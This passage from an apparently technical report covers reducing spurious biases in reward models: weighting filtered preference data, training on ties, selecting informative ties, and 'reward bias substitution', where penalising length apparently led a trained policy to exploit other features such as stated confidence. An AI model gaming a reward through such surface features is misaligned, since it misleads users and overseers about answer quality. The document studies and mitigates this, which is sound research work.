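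Pairs lose more precision than single responses. If each response skips the screen independently, a pair in which both responses lack both features gets a weight of 100, and the effective sample falls to 16% of the kept pairs. Letting whole pairs skip the screen limits the weight to 10 and raises the effective sample to 33%.

Weighting can also correct label-dependent selection if the developer knows the click rate for each label. In the earlier two-language example, the second group's 16 thumbs-up came at a 2% click rate and its 16 thumbs-down at an 8% click rate. Dividing each count by its rate gives 800 and 200, which returns approval to 80%. A survey of randomly chosen users could measure such rates, while ImplicitRM is designed to infer them from the feedback itself.

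Weighting can fail completely when a filter keeps only labels that agree with a judge model. If the judge model always gives the same verdict on a pair, the filter removes every human label that contradicts it, leaving none to weight. Only a sample that bypasses the filter preserves these labels.

That sample will contain the careless ratings and poor responses that the developer wanted to filter out. It may also include few examples of a rare combination, and it inherits any bias in the choice of prompts and raters.

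### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues, whose theory of spurious weights appeared earlier, propose adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features and picking each winner at random. They call this tie training. Let $m$ be the difference between the two responses' scores. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12 \log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

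which is smallest at $m = 0$. At $m = 2$ it is 1.13 instead of 0.69. Because the responses are equally correct, changing the weight on correctness doesn't affect $m$. Training can reduce the loss only by shrinking the spurious weights, and it stops pushing once the two scores are equal.

For the reward model that could see only length, longer answers won 70% of comparisons and earned a bonus of 0.85. If 30% of the training pairs are ties that differ in length, the longer answer wins 64% overall and the bonus falls to 0.58. Ties with a larger contrast do more. With $\alpha$ for the share of ordinary pairs, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ for the average squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs and ties, the paper's theory limits the remaining fraction of the spurious weight to

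$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

when score differences are small and the spurious differences are equally large in every direction. With 30% ties and a squared contrast five times that of ordinary pairs, at most 32% of the weight remains.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on the earlier hotel comparisons. They made ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal quality and choosing the winner at random. In each pair, one hotel had the most attractive irrelevant attributes, such as lobby size, and the other had the least attractive. As a control, they made other ties in which the irrelevant attributes were still correlated with quality, so the two hotels were similar in these as well.

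| Training data | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| 30% ties with little contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 30% ties with strong contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The two kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the extra ten points on reversed pairs must come from the contrast. In a separate test that varied the number of ties, the first 10% raised accuracy on reversed pairs by 11.4 points, and further ties helped less. The ties didn't remove the problem completely, since scores still differ across the three columns and a model that ignored the irrelevant attributes would score about the same in all of them.

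The experiment used a small model and synthetic hotels whose quality the researchers had calculated, but nobody can be sure that two real answers are equally good. The theory provides no method for finding equally good pairs, although near-ties were enough in the experiments. A developer can edit the feature if it is known. Otherwise, Moya and colleagues suggest changing many features at once or pairing responses to other prompts, much like the prompt-swapping method covered earlier.

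A bigger danger is that random labels can erase a real preference, such as when people like the longer of two answers that differ only in length. Letting raters label such pairs avoids having to decide in advance whether people have a preference. If the raters are indifferent, their choices will split evenly and have the same effect as random labels. Otherwise, the labels will preserve their preference.

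Ties that raters declare themselves are another source, and they may differ in features no developer has thought of.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tie doesn't change the model if the model already scores both responses equally. In their follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show that a tie's effect on the model is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two scores, so the effect levels off when the scores are far apart. They first train a policy on ordinary pairs, use it to score both responses in every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest score differences. They then train a new policy on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

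They also tested a rule that uses more computation to estimate how each tie would change the model's overall reliance on spurious features. A tie can increase this reliance if it pushes the weights in the wrong direction. The simple rule did about as well on the hotel task and better on a second one.

In a new version of the hotel task, a model trained without ties was right on 30.5% of pairs when the correlation was reversed. Adding 500 random ties from a pool of 2,000 raised its accuracy to 74.6%, and adding the 500 with the largest score differences raised it to 92.1%. Adding all 2,000 ties raised it to 95.3%.

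The second task used real safety data. The researchers chose pairs with one safe and one unsafe response from the same model, then inserted blue diamond emoji so that the safe response usually had more. To make a tie, they removed the emoji from the safe response. When the unsafe response had more emoji, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties, compared with 59.3% with random ones.

Using the full pool also lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on pairs like those in training. Some loss is expected because the emoji helped predict the winner in those pairs. A developer who judged the method only on such pairs would reject it.

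Correcting an existing model worked less well than training a new one. When the researchers continued training the original hotel policy with all 2,000 ties, it reached only 80.2% accuracy on reversed pairs. Its accuracy had improved, but it had also become more sensitive to changes in the irrelevant attributes.

These tasks were built so that the edits couldn't affect quality. With real text, a large score difference could mean that an edit damaged the answer. The selection rule would then favor pairs that aren't ties, so someone should check the selected pairs before training.

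### Does correcting one feature shift the problem to another?

Lamparth and colleagues object that removing one bias from a reward may make the policy exploit another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery correlate with each other, and each partly predicts quality, so correcting for one can change the others.

For example, suppose half of a starting policy's answers are long and half contain hedges such as "probably". Hedging adds words, so 80% of the long answers are hedged but only 20% of the short ones. A developer subtracts 0.85 from the reward of long answers, and nothing else affects the reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, training reduces the share of long answers from 50% to 15%. It also reduces the share of hedged answers from 50% to 29%, so the policy's answers sound more confident even though training has added no knowledge.

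If hedging and length had been unrelated in the starting policy, the same penalty would have left hedging at 50%. A benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers would give the same result either way, because the reward is the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction and test data, which differ only in the starting policy. In the first, the correction improves quality without changing other spurious features. In the second, it improves quality but changes another spurious feature. In the third, it changes another feature without improving quality, and in the fourth, it lowers quality. No score on the test data can distinguish these cases, even if it uses the true reward. Measuring quality and the other features in the policy's own answers before and after the correction can distinguish them.

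In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to maximize a public reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the answer's length. The table compares the results with no penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
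| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-ended accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused confidence to rise and open-ended accuracy to fall. The rise in confidence is the better evidence of substitution, since nobody had targeted confidence. The drop in accuracy isn't evidence by itself, because shorter answers may leave out useful reasoning.

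They also re-tested a published method that removes the overall trend between length and reward. When they pooled answers to different prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for policy training, four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards. For three of them, the new correlation was stronger than the original one.

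Of 30 published mitigation methods the team surveyed, none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve improved the policy's measured quality, but their developers hadn't tracked the other spurious features. The lack of evidence doesn't mean these methods failed. The classification is also strict, because it counts any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even one that reverses an earlier distortion. For example, if a length bonus had increased hedging, a method that removed the bonus would also reduce hedging, and would therefore count as contaminated.

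### How the designs hold up

The objection applies most directly to edited pairs and ties that target one feature. Suppose winners are slightly longer and have slightly more headings, each by 0.1 on average on a scale where the typical difference is 1, because both features correlate with a quality that the reward model can't detect. If the differences in length and headings have a correlation of 0.6, the linear theory from earlier gives each feature a weight of 0.125. When half of the training pairs are ties that differ only in length, the weight on length falls to 0.05, but the weight on headings rises to 0.17. If the ties instead vary length and headings independently, both weights fall to 0.08.

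Varying several features therefore protects better than varying one. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models against several biases at once, and the models' agreement with people improved for length, jargon and vagueness. They tested the models on fixed pairs and RewardBench, so their results can't show how a policy trained with those models would behave.

Random assignment and shared sources are less exposed because they don't target a particular feature. Random assignment removes the link between raters and prompts whatever the raters' tastes are, and a shared source removes differences between models even if no one has noticed them. Neither prevents a policy from exploiting correlations that remain among the features of its answers. Weighting restores the original pool's mix of responses, but a trained policy's responses may soon differ from that mix. For the same reason, a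 random unfiltered sample can show what a filter did but can't show that the final policy is sound.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward with at least two starting policies and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers. This test applies to all of the designs, but it can only detect shifts in the features measured.

### A plan for 10,000 pairs

The following plan is this report's own example of how to combine the designs. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are only a starting point.

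| Pairs | How the developer makes them | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | One of five models writes both answers, and a random rater judges them | Training |
| 1,000 | Raters write the prompts, then the writer and a random second rater both judge the answers | Training, and measuring the effect of self-written prompts |
| 1,500 | A language model rewrites one answer twice, so that the versions differ in length, formatting, jargon, confidence or agreement with the user (300 pairs each) | Training, and measuring tastes |
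| 1,000 | Random, unscreened answers, some from a sixth model that appears nowhere else | Held back for testing the reward model |
| 500 | Trained policies write the answers later | Held back for testing the policies |

The developer randomises which rater gets each prompt, which answer appears first, and which of the five models writes a pair. Specialist questions go to random raters within a qualified group, and a tenth of these questions also go to a rater outside it. Every recruitment wave receives the same mix of topics, and later waves also rate some pairs from the first, so that a change in raters doesn't look like a difference between topics.

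The developer may screen out poor answers from the 6,000 ordinary pairs before rating, but for a random tenth of the pairs, both answers skip the screen. The developer records each pair's chance of being kept, uses it to weight the pairs, and never drops a pair because of its label. Raters may declare ties, which stay in the training data with a randomly chosen winner. If a rater fails an attention test, the developer flags that rater's labels instead of deleting them, then trains both with and without them.

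Each record includes an anonymous rater ID, the date, the recruitment wave, the version of the instructions, the prompt's author, and the model and settings used for each answer. Raters don't see scores from existing reward models. Seed1.5-VL used such scores to suggest rankings to annotators, which saves time but could carry old biases into new labels.

The edited pairs keep the raters' own labels, except for ties. With 300 pairs per feature, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong preference but not a weak one. Some of these pairs should vary two features independently, to reduce the risk of shifting weight from one feature to the other.

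The developer doesn't use the 1,000 test pairs until the reward model is final, because repeated use would turn them into training data. For the last 500 comparisons, the developer takes two different starting models and trains two copies of each, one with a reward learned with the edited pairs and one with a reward learned without them. Raters compare 250 pairs of answers for each starting model, while automatic tools measure length, confidence and sycophancy.

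The plan needs about 11,000 judgements in total, plus the repeats across groups and waves. It would still miss a trait that all six models share, because every answer would have it.
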